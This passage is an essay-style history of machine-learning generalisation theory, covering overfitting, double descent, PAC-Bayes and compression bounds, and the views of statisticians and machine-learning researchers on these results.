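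This is strong evidence against the advice to use fewer parameters than data points, but it does not support exact fitting. On most tasks, Caruana and colleagues kept training beyond the point of best performance, and concluded that early stopping was critical for networks of every size. On an artificial problem, conjugate gradient, a faster training method, reached a lower training error than ordinary training but predicted worse. The experiments of the 1990s therefore anticipated the later finding that very large networks can predict well, but the researchers who ran them still saw a close fit to the training data as a danger.

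### Fitting first and selecting afterwards

By 2017 some practitioners deliberately started with a network that could overfit. Hsu's slides paraphrase a January 2017 lecture in which Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a deep-learning researcher, advised choosing a network large enough to overfit the training data easily, then adding regularisation. Overfitting first is a check that the network is large enough and that training works. Regularisation may then move the network away from an exact fit, so the advice supports exact fitting as a starting point but not necessarily as the final result.

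Recht goes further and says his own recipe of comparing exact fits on a test set "has been tried and true since 1962". That was the era of the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's trainable image classifier. According to Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), the machine had 400 light sensors and adjusted its weights whenever it misclassified a picture. If some setting of the weights classifies every picture correctly, this procedure will find one after a limited number of mistakes. With 400 weights, such a setting exists for almost any 400 pictures, whatever their labels. Hardt and Recht argue that machine learning today is "surprisingly similar to pattern classification of the 1960s".

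The perceptron supports Recht's claim that people have long trained models to an exact fit, but it is poor evidence that they did so successfully with noisy labels. When no exact fit exists, the perceptron keeps changing its weights indefinitely. Exact fitting was also not the general practice in the decades that followed. Users of decision trees pruned them, users of support vector machines accepted some training errors, and neural-network programmers stopped training early, all deliberately giving up an exact fit. Recht's date is defensible for problems with nearly clean labels. For noisy ones, the nearest-neighbour theorem of 1967 showed an error penalty that remains however much data is added, and good practical results came only with boosting and random forests.

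## Whether long-standing theory explains the results

A curve plotted in 1989 may have had no explanation at the time, and a theory can cover a result that nobody has yet observed. Wilson argues that theories several decades old already account for benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised models. He writes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", where generalisation means predicting well on new data. He does not try to settle who came first or claim that researchers understand deep learning fully.

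Long-standing theories explain much of the results. They show how a very large model can predict well, and they have given informative error bounds for real networks. But nearly all of those bounds date from 2017 or later, after Zhang's experiments of 2016, and the theories do not predict which solutions training will find.

### Soft preferences in place of hard limits

Wilson's central idea is the soft inductive bias. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method choose one solution over another when both fit the data. A hard bias removes solutions altogether, as when a programmer allows only straight lines. A soft bias keeps every solution available but charges more for some than for others. His running example is a polynomial with coefficients $w_0,\dots,w_J$, which training chooses so as to minimise

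$$\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_{j=0}^{J}\gamma^{\,j}w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1.$$

With $\gamma=2$, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty on the $x$ term and 1,024 on the $x^{10}$ term. If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty keeps the coefficients of the higher terms close to zero, however large $J$ is. When the data are more complicated, the higher terms improve the fit enough to outweigh their penalty.

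Wilson fitted a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty of this kind. It described both simple and complicated curves reasonably well and could also fit pure noise perfectly. Trefethen's high-degree polynomials improved in the same way when he penalised the higher degrees more heavily.

A soft bias can also replace a limit built into a network's design. In 2021 Wilson and two co-authors studied molecules, whose properties do not change under rotation. A network with a preference for rotational symmetry did as well as one that had the symmetry built in. On data with only approximate symmetry, or none, the network with the preference did much better.

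These examples undermine the idea that a model must be small to avoid overfitting. They explain neural networks less well, because Wilson built the preference for simple solutions into the polynomial, and he acknowledges that a network's implicit regularisation works differently. The Gaussian process that reproduces Zhang's noisy-label experiment has the same limitation, since its preference for smooth functions comes from a chosen prior. The claim that networks predict well for the same reason requires a measure of simplicity that applies to networks as well as to these models.

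### A guarantee that counts bits

The measure Wilson proposes is the length of the shortest description of the trained model. The theorem behind it is elementary. Before seeing any data, give each possible model $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $n$ training examples, every model satisfies

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

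For a single model fixed in advance, the chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. The proof chooses a different $t$ for each model so that this bound equals $\delta P(h)$, and the chances then sum to at most $\delta$ over all the models. The guarantee holds even if the prior is false and the training procedure doesn't use it, though a badly chosen prior makes the guarantee weaker.

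Suppose a code describes each model in $L$ bits, and no description is the beginning of another. The weights $2^{-L}$ then add up to at most 1, and $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ becomes $L\ln 2$. For 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, and 95% confidence, the theorem gives these limits:

| Description of the model | Largest gap between training and test error |
|---|---|
| 356 bits | 0.05 |
| 1,438 bits | 0.10 |
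| 8,000 bits | 0.24 |
| 144,000 bits | 1.00 |
| 320 million bits (10 million parameters of 32 bits each) | 47 |

A limit of 1 or more carries no information. A network with 10 million parameters gets a useful guarantee only if someone can describe it in much less than 144,000 bits, or about a seventieth of a bit per parameter. The number of parameters does not appear in the theorem, so a larger network that compresses to a smaller file has a better guarantee.

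When Zhang and colleagues republished their article in 2021, they retitled it *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* and turned their experiment into a test for any proposed measure: its value must differ between networks trained on true labels and on random ones. Description length passes this test. Given the pictures, a network that fits the labels can be used to recover them, so the network's description must be at least as long as that of the labels. For 50,000 random labels in ten categories, that is about 166,000 bits on average. The theorem then allows a gap of 1.07, which correctly guarantees nothing, since the true gap is 0.9. True labels follow patterns, so a much shorter description may be enough.

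This does answer the 2016 article, which had said there was no known precise measure by which such networks are simple. But the test is easy to pass. Training time also passes it, because the networks took longer to fit random labels, and that difference in time explains little on its own.

The 2021 article also reported a problem for the most popular alternative, the size of the weights. The researchers' exact kernel fit to MNIST had a norm of about 220. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the test error halved to 0.6%. They concluded that a small norm is only a very small part of the explanation. Their survey of later work gave one sentence to PAC-Bayes theory, the framework Wilson relies on most.

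### PAC-Bayes and the price of a weight

A file-size guarantee charges for every digit of every weight, including digits that make no difference to the predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid much of this cost. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) They concern a whole distribution $Q$ of networks, from which one draws a network at random to make each prediction. As before, someone must fix a prior $P$ without looking at the data. One version says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

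$$\text{average test error}\le\text{average training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac n\delta+2}{2n-1}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior $P$. Take a single weight whose prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose training moves it to 0.5. If the weight must be set only to within about 0.1, the divergence is 2.8 bits. If it must be set to within 0.001, the divergence is 9.4 bits. A weight that does not matter can keep its prior distribution and adds nothing to the divergence. A network with millions of weights can therefore have a small divergence if most of them tolerate large changes.

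This idea was old by 2016. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp trained small networks while keeping the description of their weights short. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for "flat" solutions, whose weights need less precision. In 2002 John Langford and Rich Caruana computed a PAC-Bayes bound for networks with two hidden units.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended the method to networks with millions of weights trained on only tens of thousands of examples. They trained each network as usual on a two-class version of MNIST, then searched for a broad normal distribution near the trained weights that made the bound as small as possible. The bounds on test error were between 16% and 22%, where guessing would give 50%. The error measured on held-out data was about 3%. As far as they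 knew, these were the first informative bounds for networks with more weights than examples.

Dziugaite and Roy also evaluated the best error bounds based on the size of the weights on trained networks, and all of them were above 100%. This matters for the claim that theorists already had an explanation, because many believed that such bounds explained the behaviour of networks at least qualitatively. Zhang's experiments prompted the study, so the framework's first successful use on large networks came after those experiments, although the framework itself is older.

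### From handwritten digits to photographs

The next step was to compress networks and use their compressed length to bound their error. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) did this for a network trained on ImageNet and obtained an error bound of 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. The paper describes its bounds as "far from tight".

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made compression part of the training. They started from random weights and let training change them only along a limited number of random directions, which left far fewer numbers to store. They rounded those numbers to a few permitted values during training and used shorter codes for the more common values.

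| Dataset | Guessing, error (%) | Bound, prior fixed without the data (%) | Bound, prior trained on part of the data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

Wilson, who co-wrote the 2022 article, cites the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight. That figure comes from the last column, where the researchers used some of the training data to choose the prior and computed the bound on the rest. The prior is then already a trained network, and the remaining data serve much the same purpose as a test set. Lotfi and colleagues checked this by measuring the prior network's error on the remaining data and adding a standard margin for chance, which gave results at least as good as earlier bounds of this type. They concluded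 that such bounds explain no more than the prior does, and that the other column is more informative.

The fairer figure for CIFAR-10 is therefore 58.2%, which is well below the 90% error expected from guessing but far above the 11% to 14% error of Zhang's small Inception network. For anyone who only wants to know the error, a test set is much more precise, since 10,000 new pictures are enough to estimate it to within about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

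The bounds are more useful for comparisons. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the images' pixels, the networks became harder to compress and the bound got worse, as it should. Building rotational symmetry into a network improved the bound on rotated digits, and starting from a network already trained on another dataset also improved the bound. According to Wilson, the bounds can also follow the second descent, where larger networks fit equally well but compress to smaller files.

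### Bounds for language models

Later studies extended the method to language models with billions of parameters. For a model that predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the relevant quantity is the description length per training token. With $V$ possible tokens and $C$ for the description length per token in natural-log units, the bound exceeds the training loss by roughly

$$C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,$$

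where $\Sigma$ depends on how much the loss varies. If a model has 20 training tokens per parameter, a common recipe, and each parameter takes 4 bits, $C$ is 0.14. With the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 and $\Sigma$ left out, the penalty is about 2.0. At one bit per parameter it would be about 0.64. Guessing all tokens with equal probability costs 10.8 on the same scale.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) got close to one bit per parameter by describing the training instead of the weights. A "student" model repeatedly proposes samples of text, and a "teacher" model, which learns from real text, picks one for the student to train on. The description records only which proposals the teacher picked. Anyone with that record, the starting weights and the same random numbers can repeat the student's training exactly. Each pick takes few bits when the two models nearly agree, so the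 description grows quickly only when the teacher has learned something the student hasn't. The resulting bounds are the best so far for models with billions of parameters, and they get tighter as models grow.

However, the description covers the student, not a model trained in the ordinary way. These language models also bear only indirectly on the dispute about exact fits, because they see 20 tokens per parameter in a single pass and don't come close to memorising their data. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose while the training loss kept falling, so the theory predicts ordinary overfitting in this case.

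### The limits of uniform convergence

Vapnik's guarantees rest on uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability over the training set, training and test error are close for every model in a set at once. The guarantee then holds for whichever model training picks from that set. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that such guarantees can fail completely for models that predict well.

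For part of their evidence, they trained five-layer networks on MNIST with more and more examples, according to *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 blog post about their article. Test error fell, as expected, but the bounds that theorists had proposed since 2016, which depend on the trained network's weights and margins, rose.

They also constructed a simple case in which each input has a few coordinates that carry the label and a very large number $D$ of coordinates that contain only noise, each with variance $1/D$. After one step of training from zero, the weights are a sum of the training inputs, with signs that depend on the labels. Suppose the informative coordinates add 0.5 to the score for the correct class. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 noise coordinates, the noise in a new input typically shifts the score by only about 0.1, so the classifier is almost always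 right on new inputs. The noise in a training example adds about 1, because the weights already contain that same noise. If the sign of the noise in every training example is reversed after training, the noise subtracts about 1 instead, so the score drops to about −0.5 and the classifier gets nearly all of these examples wrong.

The reversed training set was exactly as likely to occur as the original, so a uniform guarantee cannot exclude it as unusual. The guarantee must therefore allow for a classifier whose error is close to 0 on test data and close to 1 on an ordinary sample. The gap it permits between the two errors is then also close to 1, even if it covers only classifiers that gradient descent actually produces. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to tell two spheres apart. The network predicted new points well, but it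 got every training point wrong after they moved the points to the opposite spheres and switched their labels.

For classification and regression, a well-known theorem makes uniform convergence necessary for learning. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this theorem concerns whole learning problems, so it does not help explain why a particular algorithm works on particular data. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), leaves open the possibility that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

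Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro gave the most constructive reply in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020). They noted that the model on which the argument depends has low test error and high error on the sample, which is harmless. They then studied minimum-norm regression with a few useful features and an unlimited number of junk features, where an exact fit to noisy data approaches the best possible prediction. Ordinary uniform convergence fails there too, but it works when restricted to models with zero training error and small weights. Among all exact fits whose norm is at most $\alpha$ times that of the minimum-norm solution, the worst has a test error of $\alpha^2$ times the noise variance in the limit. A solution with a norm 10% above the minimum therefore has a test error at most 21% above the best possible.

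In 1984, Leslie Valiant was already using guarantees that apply only to models with zero training error, so a long-standing tool does explain this case of benign overfitting. The proof that such guarantees are precise enough to explain it was new, and it covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument also affects the bit-counting bound. The bound's proof works equally well in both directions, so it too must allow for the reversed training set, and any full description of their linear classifier must be too long to give a useful guarantee. But deleting the weights that store noise would leave a classifier that can be described briefly and predicts new inputs just as well. Compression bounds avoid the problem this way. They give a guarantee for a simplified model, such as Qiu's student, but do not explain why the original, with all its stored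 noise, predicts about as well.

### Why training finds compressible solutions

A compression bound guarantees that a network will predict well if it has a short description. Researchers check this condition by training the network and measuring it. The theorem does not depend on how they found the network, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes in extending such bounds to another kind of training. The guarantee is therefore very general, but it cannot explain why ordinary training produces compressible networks when so many incompressible ones would fit the data equally well. Dziugaite and Roy had already raised this question for further study.

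Wilson calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger models seem more biased towards compressible solutions, and offers a partial answer. Flat solutions, whose weights can change a lot with little effect on the loss, occupy more of the space of possible weights. Their share of that space may grow enormously as a network gets larger, so that almost any search would find one. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data. The resulting networks predicted about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent. If this holds generally, the bias towards simple solutions comes mainly from the network's design rather than the training algorithm.

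That would narrow the question without answering it, because one would still have to explain why the space of weights has this shape for real data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) take much the same view in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They accept that networks have an implicit bias towards simple functions and think the compression account is likely to be right, but they argue that it lacks an explanation of how the design, the data and the training process produce the compression.

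The objection does not refute Wilson's claim if "explain" means showing that good prediction follows from a known principle. But it counts against the stronger reading, that theorists in the 1990s could have said in advance that large networks would predict well. They would have needed to know that trained networks are compressible, which researchers discovered by experiment. *Why Don’t Today’s Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?* adds that researchers have proposed many measures of a trained network's "effective number of parameters", but that a large comparison found these measures correlate only weakly with how well networks predict.

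### Effective parameters and the U-shaped curve

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) defends a different piece of old theory, the U-shaped curve. It argues that double descent appears in simple models because researchers count parameters in a misleading way. The study covers trees, boosting and linear regression, but not deep networks.

The case is clearest for trees, where Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree and then added more trees. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied when they made this switch. The peak in test error moved with the switch, and they could remove it altogether. Test error was U-shaped or levelled off as a fixed number of trees grew larger, and it only fell as they added more trees of a fixed size. Belkin and colleagues' boosting experiment had the same flaw, because they first added rounds of boosting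 and then averaged several boosted models.

Linear regression is harder to explain, because the experimenter only adds features. Curth and colleagues prove that, when there are more features than the $n$ training examples, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to finding the $n$ directions in which the training inputs vary, without using the outcomes, and then fitting ordinary least squares to those directions. The number of fitted coefficients therefore stays at $n$ beyond the threshold, and extra features only improve the directions.

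The mathematics is right, but the comparison with trees is imperfect. In the tree experiment, a person decided when to switch, whereas in regression a single rule (take the shortest of the best-fitting solutions) applies on both sides of the threshold, and gradient descent started from zero follows it automatically. Under that rule, the error peak stays where the number of features equals the number of examples. Curth and colleagues moved the peak by fixing the number of directions at other values, which is a different method of fitting.

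They then replace the number of parameters with an effective number. Each of these methods predicts with a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The effective number is $n$ times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. For an average of the $k$ nearest neighbours, it is $n/k$. When they plot test error against this number, the double-descent curves become U-shaped.

One can test this on the earlier regression example in which the outcome also depends on features left out of the model. For uncorrelated features, the effective number is $np/(n-p)$ below the threshold and $n^2/(p-n)$ above it. With 200 examples, each effective number therefore belongs to two models:

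| Effective parameters | Features in the smaller model | Its excess risk | Features in the larger model | Its excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 6.44 | 400 | 4.94 |
| 80 | 57 | 5.20 | 700 | 4.33 |
| 50 | 40 | 5.00 | 1,000 | 4.40 |

Plotted against the effective number of parameters, the curve folds back onto two U-shaped branches instead of one, and the branch of larger models has lower error. The effective number explains why the peak disappears from the plot, but not why a model with 700 features beats one with 57. Explaining that requires the other half of Curth's account, that extra features provide better directions to fit.

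The measure also makes the explanation nearly circular. If the noise has the same variance everywhere, the variance of a prediction is the noise variance times the sum of the squared weights. The effective number of parameters is therefore the variance on another scale, so error is expected to rise with it once bias is small. The U-shaped curve still holds as a description of variance, but it can't guide the choice of how many parameters to use, because nobody can tell the effective number from a model's size before fitting it.

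### The argument in 2026

*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective on the forum LessWrong, identifies Zhang's article as the paper in its title but acknowledges that the title exaggerates. It uses "deep learning theory" fairly narrowly, to mean the attempt to explain how neural networks behave in practice by extending classical guarantees to them. Asked what the experiments would have shown if the classical measures had been right, its author replied that networks would have failed to fit random labels or would have needed perhaps a hundred times as many training steps, whereas they actually needed only a few times as many.

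A reader raised an objection similar to Wilson's, noting that the standard 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David already covered PAC-Bayes and "nonuniform" learning, in which simpler models receive stronger guarantees. On this view, Zhang's experiments showed only that theorists had not yet found the right measure of complexity.

The sequel about Nagarajan and Kolter is gloomier. It argues that an adequate theory must depend much more closely on the training algorithm and the data than the earlier bounds did, and says of such results that "we still don't have those". Qiu's bounds partly meet this requirement. They depend on the whole course of training and are informative for very large models, but they apply only to a student trained in a special way. The posts' author later became slightly more optimistic about other kinds of theory, especially work that borrows from mean-field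 physics.

Simon and colleagues propose a "mechanics" of learning that would predict the average behaviour of networks during training, instead of guaranteeing their performance in the worst case. This is closer to the work of Krogh, Hertz, Bös and Opper on the perceptron in the 1990s than to Vapnik's theorems. Simon and colleagues also trace their approach to the same tradition in physics.

The reader who cited the 2014 textbook was right about its contents. But nonuniform learning gives a guarantee for any ordering of hypotheses by simplicity that is chosen in advance, and a researcher in 2016 could not have learned from the textbook which ordering would suit a network with a million weights. Dziugaite and Roy found a usable ordering in 2017, for handwritten digits sorted into two classes.

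## Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and the telling of the story

The division between statisticians and machine-learning researchers seems to explain only part of the surprise of 2016 to 2019. People who took part in these debates often cite that division, saying that statisticians taught the rule against exact fits, machine-learning researchers broke it, and neither group read the other's work. The communities did differ in their questions, their vocabulary and what they accepted as evidence. But several of the people behind the new results belonged to both, and one of the overlooked results had appeared at machine learning's own main conference.

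### Understanding a process or predicting its outcomes

The usual starting point is an essay by Leo Breiman, the statistician who had tested the margin explanation of boosting. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes two cultures. Members of the first assume that a particular kind of random process produced the data, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions about the world from them. Members of the second treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new outcomes well, using tools such as decision trees and neural networks. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture.

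The difference matters most when a model has more parameters than data points. In the earlier case, the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all exactly fit a single training example with features 1 and 2 and outcome 5. Someone estimating how strongly the first feature affects the outcome gets three different answers, although all three fits predict 10 for features 2 and 4. For features 1 and 0 they predict 5, 3 and 1, so a forecaster still needs a good way to choose among exact fits, but doesn't need to find the true weights. Breiman had seen something similar in practice when he trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

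The two cultures also checked their models differently. The first measured how well a model fitted the data used to estimate it. Extra parameters always improve that fit, so members of this culture had to limit the number of parameters or correct for it. The second tested models on data held back from training. As a consultant in the 1970s, Breiman built a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical compounds. He trained it on 25,000 compounds and tested it on another 5,000, of which it classified about 95% correctly. He accepted that a model with too many parameters can look better than it is, but a test set shows this without anyone having to count parameters.

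The two cultures published in different places. Breiman complained that every article in the *Annals of Statistics* began by assuming a model for the data. He pointed readers to the *Machine Learning* journal and the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, now called NeurIPS, for work from the second culture. He described its members as young computer scientists, physicists and engineers, "plus a few aging statisticians".

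The journal printed replies from other statisticians, including David Cox, who thought Breiman's picture of mainstream statistics was partly a caricature. Cox pointed out that many predictions concern conditions unlike those in the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. A test set from the old conditions cannot check such a prediction. Cox also commented on one kind of exact fit, a boundary that separates two classes perfectly. He wrote that mainstream statisticians distrusted such a boundary because they thought it unlikely in advance and expected it to be unstable, but that whether it worked was ultimately an empirical question.

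The reply by Bradley Efron, a leading statistician, came closest to the later debate. He noted that the new algorithms sometimes had "more knobs than data points" and could still be very successful. He argued that some form of bias, even if hidden, had to be helping them unless the bias-variance trade-off had stopped applying. Belkin and colleagues gave a related answer 18 years later, in 2019, when they attributed the second descent to a preference for smooth functions. Efron meant bias in the statistical sense, an error in the average prediction, and he didn't foresee a second descent, but he had described the puzzle and the general form of a solution.

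Efron and Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, also doubted that the cultures were so separate. Efron said the prediction culture around Stanford was much bigger than 2%. Hoadley described how his company's engineers had used algorithmic methods to build scores since the 1960s.

### One vocabulary or two

In the 1990s Robert Tibshirani, a co-author of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, wrote a joke glossary for translating between the fields. A blog post, *statistics vs machine learning fight* (2008), reproduces it. Some of the entries are:

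| Machine learning | Statistics |
|---|---|
| weights | parameters |
| learning | fitting |
| generalization | test set performance |
| supervised learning | regression/classification |
| large grant = $1,000,000 | large grant = $50,000 |

People joke that machine learning is statistics with new words and more money. The words the two fields share can cause more trouble than the new ones. To a statistician, "inference" means drawing conclusions about the process behind the data, but machine-learning engineers use it to mean running a trained model to get a prediction. "Bias" can mean a systematic error or the constant term in a formula.

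Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Deep Double Descent*, thinks the glossary misses the point. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, he argues that deep learning uses statistical terms for a radically different process. He compares fitting a curve with teaching mathematics to a student. Mixing data from two sources can make curve fitting harder, whereas a student benefits from varied exercises. The choice of penalty matters a great deal in curve fitting, but a student can learn much the same skills from different textbooks. Barak finds that networks trained on large amounts of unlabelled data behave more like the student.

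Barak admits that the comparison with a student is imperfect, and one part of it fits poorly with his earlier work. More practice is supposed to help the student, but *Deep Double Descent*, which he co-wrote, found that extra data could make a network worse. This happened near the interpolation threshold, so more data may still help in general, as he suggests.

Barak also thinks that overparameterisation is "not crucial" to the success of deep learning. In his view, the absolute size of networks matters, not their size relative to their data. He notes that even very large language models have still larger datasets, and he cites experiments in which networks behaved similarly whether they saw a limited dataset many times or fresh examples only once. If he is right, the dispute about exact fits concerns a real puzzle, but not the main reason deep learning works.

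### Old inputs and new inputs

"Prediction error" can refer to two different tests. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, argues that statisticians formed much of their intuition from problems with fixed inputs. In a drug trial, for example, researchers might choose five doses and predict future outcomes at those same doses. Machine-learning researchers almost always test on new inputs.

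Suppose, for example, that the true outcome equals the input, the noise has variance 0.04, and the two nearest training inputs are 0 and 1. One method uses the outcome at the nearest training input as its prediction, and a second, less flexible method averages the outcomes at the nearest two.

| Input to predict | Outcomes averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a training input) | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
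| 0 (a training input) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 (a new input) | 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 (a new input) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

At the training input, averaging the two outcomes halves the variance but introduces bias, so there is a trade-off. At the new input, averaging reduces both variance and bias. The nearest outcome is on average 0.4 too low there, while the average of the two is 0.1 too high.

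Curth found the same thing in a simulation with 100 training examples and five input variables. On new inputs, increasing the number of neighbours from one towards ten reduced both bias and variance. Even without noise, averaging several neighbours gave the best predictions, although the single nearest neighbour predicted the training examples perfectly. The textbook trade-off between bias and variance can therefore fail for a simple method with few input variables.

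The choice of test inputs also determines whether a second descent is possible. At the training inputs, all exact fits have the same expected error, twice the noise variance, so adding parameters beyond the threshold does not change it. The sine-wave table at the start of this history shows test error at the ten training inputs, so extending it to degree 20 or 1,000 would only have repeated the final value of 0.180. In Curth's regression experiment, error at the training inputs followed a U-shaped curve up to the threshold and then stayed flat, while error at new inputs showed double descent.

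This is a good explanation of why formulas for fixed inputs gave no sign of a second descent. It also fits the earlier record, because the physicists and the Delft researchers who saw the peak were testing on new inputs. But Curth goes further and says that double descent and the classical trade-off do not contradict each other, because they appear in different settings. This excuses the textbooks too easily. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* warns on page 221 that a model with zero training error will typically "generalize poorly", which is a claim about new data. Vapnik's theorems and the network experiments of Geman and of Morgan and Bourlard also concerned new data, so fixed inputs cannot explain why those researchers did not describe a second descent.

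The older intuition still holds when inputs recur. If a survey records age only in broad bands, many people share the same input, and a model that reproduces one person's outcome exactly will predict badly for the others.

### How machine learning set aside the physicists' theory

Some of the forgetting took place within machine learning. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, recall that both the worst-case theory of learning developed by Vapnik and others and the statistical mechanics theory of Krogh, Hertz, Opper and their colleagues attracted great attention in the 1980s and 1990s. The field then took up support vector machines and worst-case bounds, and after neural networks returned to favour, most machine-learning theorists ignored the physicists' approach.

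Martin and Mahoney give several reasons why researchers preferred worst-case theory to the physicists' approach. Worst-case theory conveniently lets researchers study how rich a class of models is separately from how to find the best model in it. The physicists' calculations are difficult, need strong assumptions about the data, and often rely on the "replica method", which mathematicians regard as non-rigorous. The physicists also let the model and the dataset grow together at a fixed ratio, whereas worst-case theory usually fixes the class of models and adds data. This limit was unfamiliar to computer scientists and statisticians, but it is the natural one for studying a peak that depends on that ratio.

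One of their examples shows what a worst-case bound can miss. A teacher labels examples using $N$ weights, each of which is either $+1$ or $-1$, and a student is any other setting of such weights. Let $e^{Ns(\varepsilon)}$ be the number of students who would get a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs wrong. Each new example eliminates a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them on average, so after $\alpha N$ examples the expected number that have made no mistakes is about

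$$\exp\left(N\left[s(\varepsilon)+\alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon)\right]\right).$$

With 1,000 weights, about $e^{416}$ students are wrong on a quarter of all inputs. After 1,000 examples, about $e^{129}$ of these remain. After 1,500, the expected number is $e^{-15}$, so almost certainly none remain. By then the same is true for every other error rate above zero, and only the teacher's weights are left. The error of a randomly chosen remaining student therefore drops suddenly to zero. If the weights can take any value, some students are always extremely close to the teacher, and the error falls smoothly in proportion to $1/\alpha$. A smooth worst-case bound can be true in both cases, but it does not show the sudden drop.

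Martin and Mahoney used this theory to interpret Zhang's experiments. They proposed that wrong labels act like a reduction in the amount of data and that stopping early acts like a rise in temperature. Enough wrong labels could then abruptly make a network predict badly, and stopping earlier could reverse this. The analogy was only qualitative, and they did not calculate where the change would occur in a real network. In Zhang's experiments the test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, with no obvious jump. The model also allows smooth changes, so this result does not refute it, but it does not support the prediction of an abrupt change either.

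Their historical complaint is easier to support. In 2001 Breiman singled out Vapnik's bounds as theory that had led to a major advance. The physicists' results were not hard to find. Bös and Opper's *Dynamics of Training* had appeared in the proceedings of the same conference that Breiman recommended, so a computer scientist could come across it without reading physics or statistics journals. The neglect was not universal, since Advani and Saxe returned to these methods in 2017 and Spigler's group of physicists did so a year later.

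### How statisticians received the new results

A year after Zhang's experiments, John D. Cook expressed a common unease in his blog post *something that bothers me about deep neural nets* (2017). Traditional statisticians avoid overfitting by limiting the number of parameters, whereas users of neural networks, he wrote, often avoid it by deliberately doing "a mediocre job of fitting the model". This described early stopping reasonably well, but Zhang's networks had predicted well even after fitting their training data perfectly.

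In 2023 a reader, Allister Bernard, asked the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman whether statisticians had studied why error falls in overparameterised models, and sent him links to work by Zhang, Nakkiran and Belkin. In *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error*, Gelman (2023) replied that he had looked at the first and didn't "quite get what they are doing".

The word "regularisation" puzzled Gelman. Zhang's 2021 article describes it as a set of algorithmic tweaks that reward simpler models and break ties between exact fits. Gelman regards it as ordinary inference under a statistical model, and thinks in particular of partial pooling. If a study covers only five patients at one hospital, for instance, partial pooling moves that hospital's estimate towards the average for all hospitals. This makes the estimate more stable without making the model simpler.

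The two meanings overlap more than this exchange suggests, since a Bayesian who uses a normal prior also arrives at ridge regression. Gelman said he was no expert on deep learning, and he neither disputed the experiments nor discussed double descent. He worried more about people fitting a model in one setting and using it in another, which had also worried Cox in 2001.

Norman Matloff, who writes about statistics and the programming language R, was more enthusiastic. In Mad (Data) Scientist's *The Notion of “Double Descent”*, he says most supposedly new ideas in statistics and machine learning are variations on a theme, but calls double descent "genuinely new". Two paragraphs later he writes that "the idea itself is not new" but has become more important because it may explain deep learning. He may mean that people knew the shape of the curve but not its relevance, though he doesn't say so.

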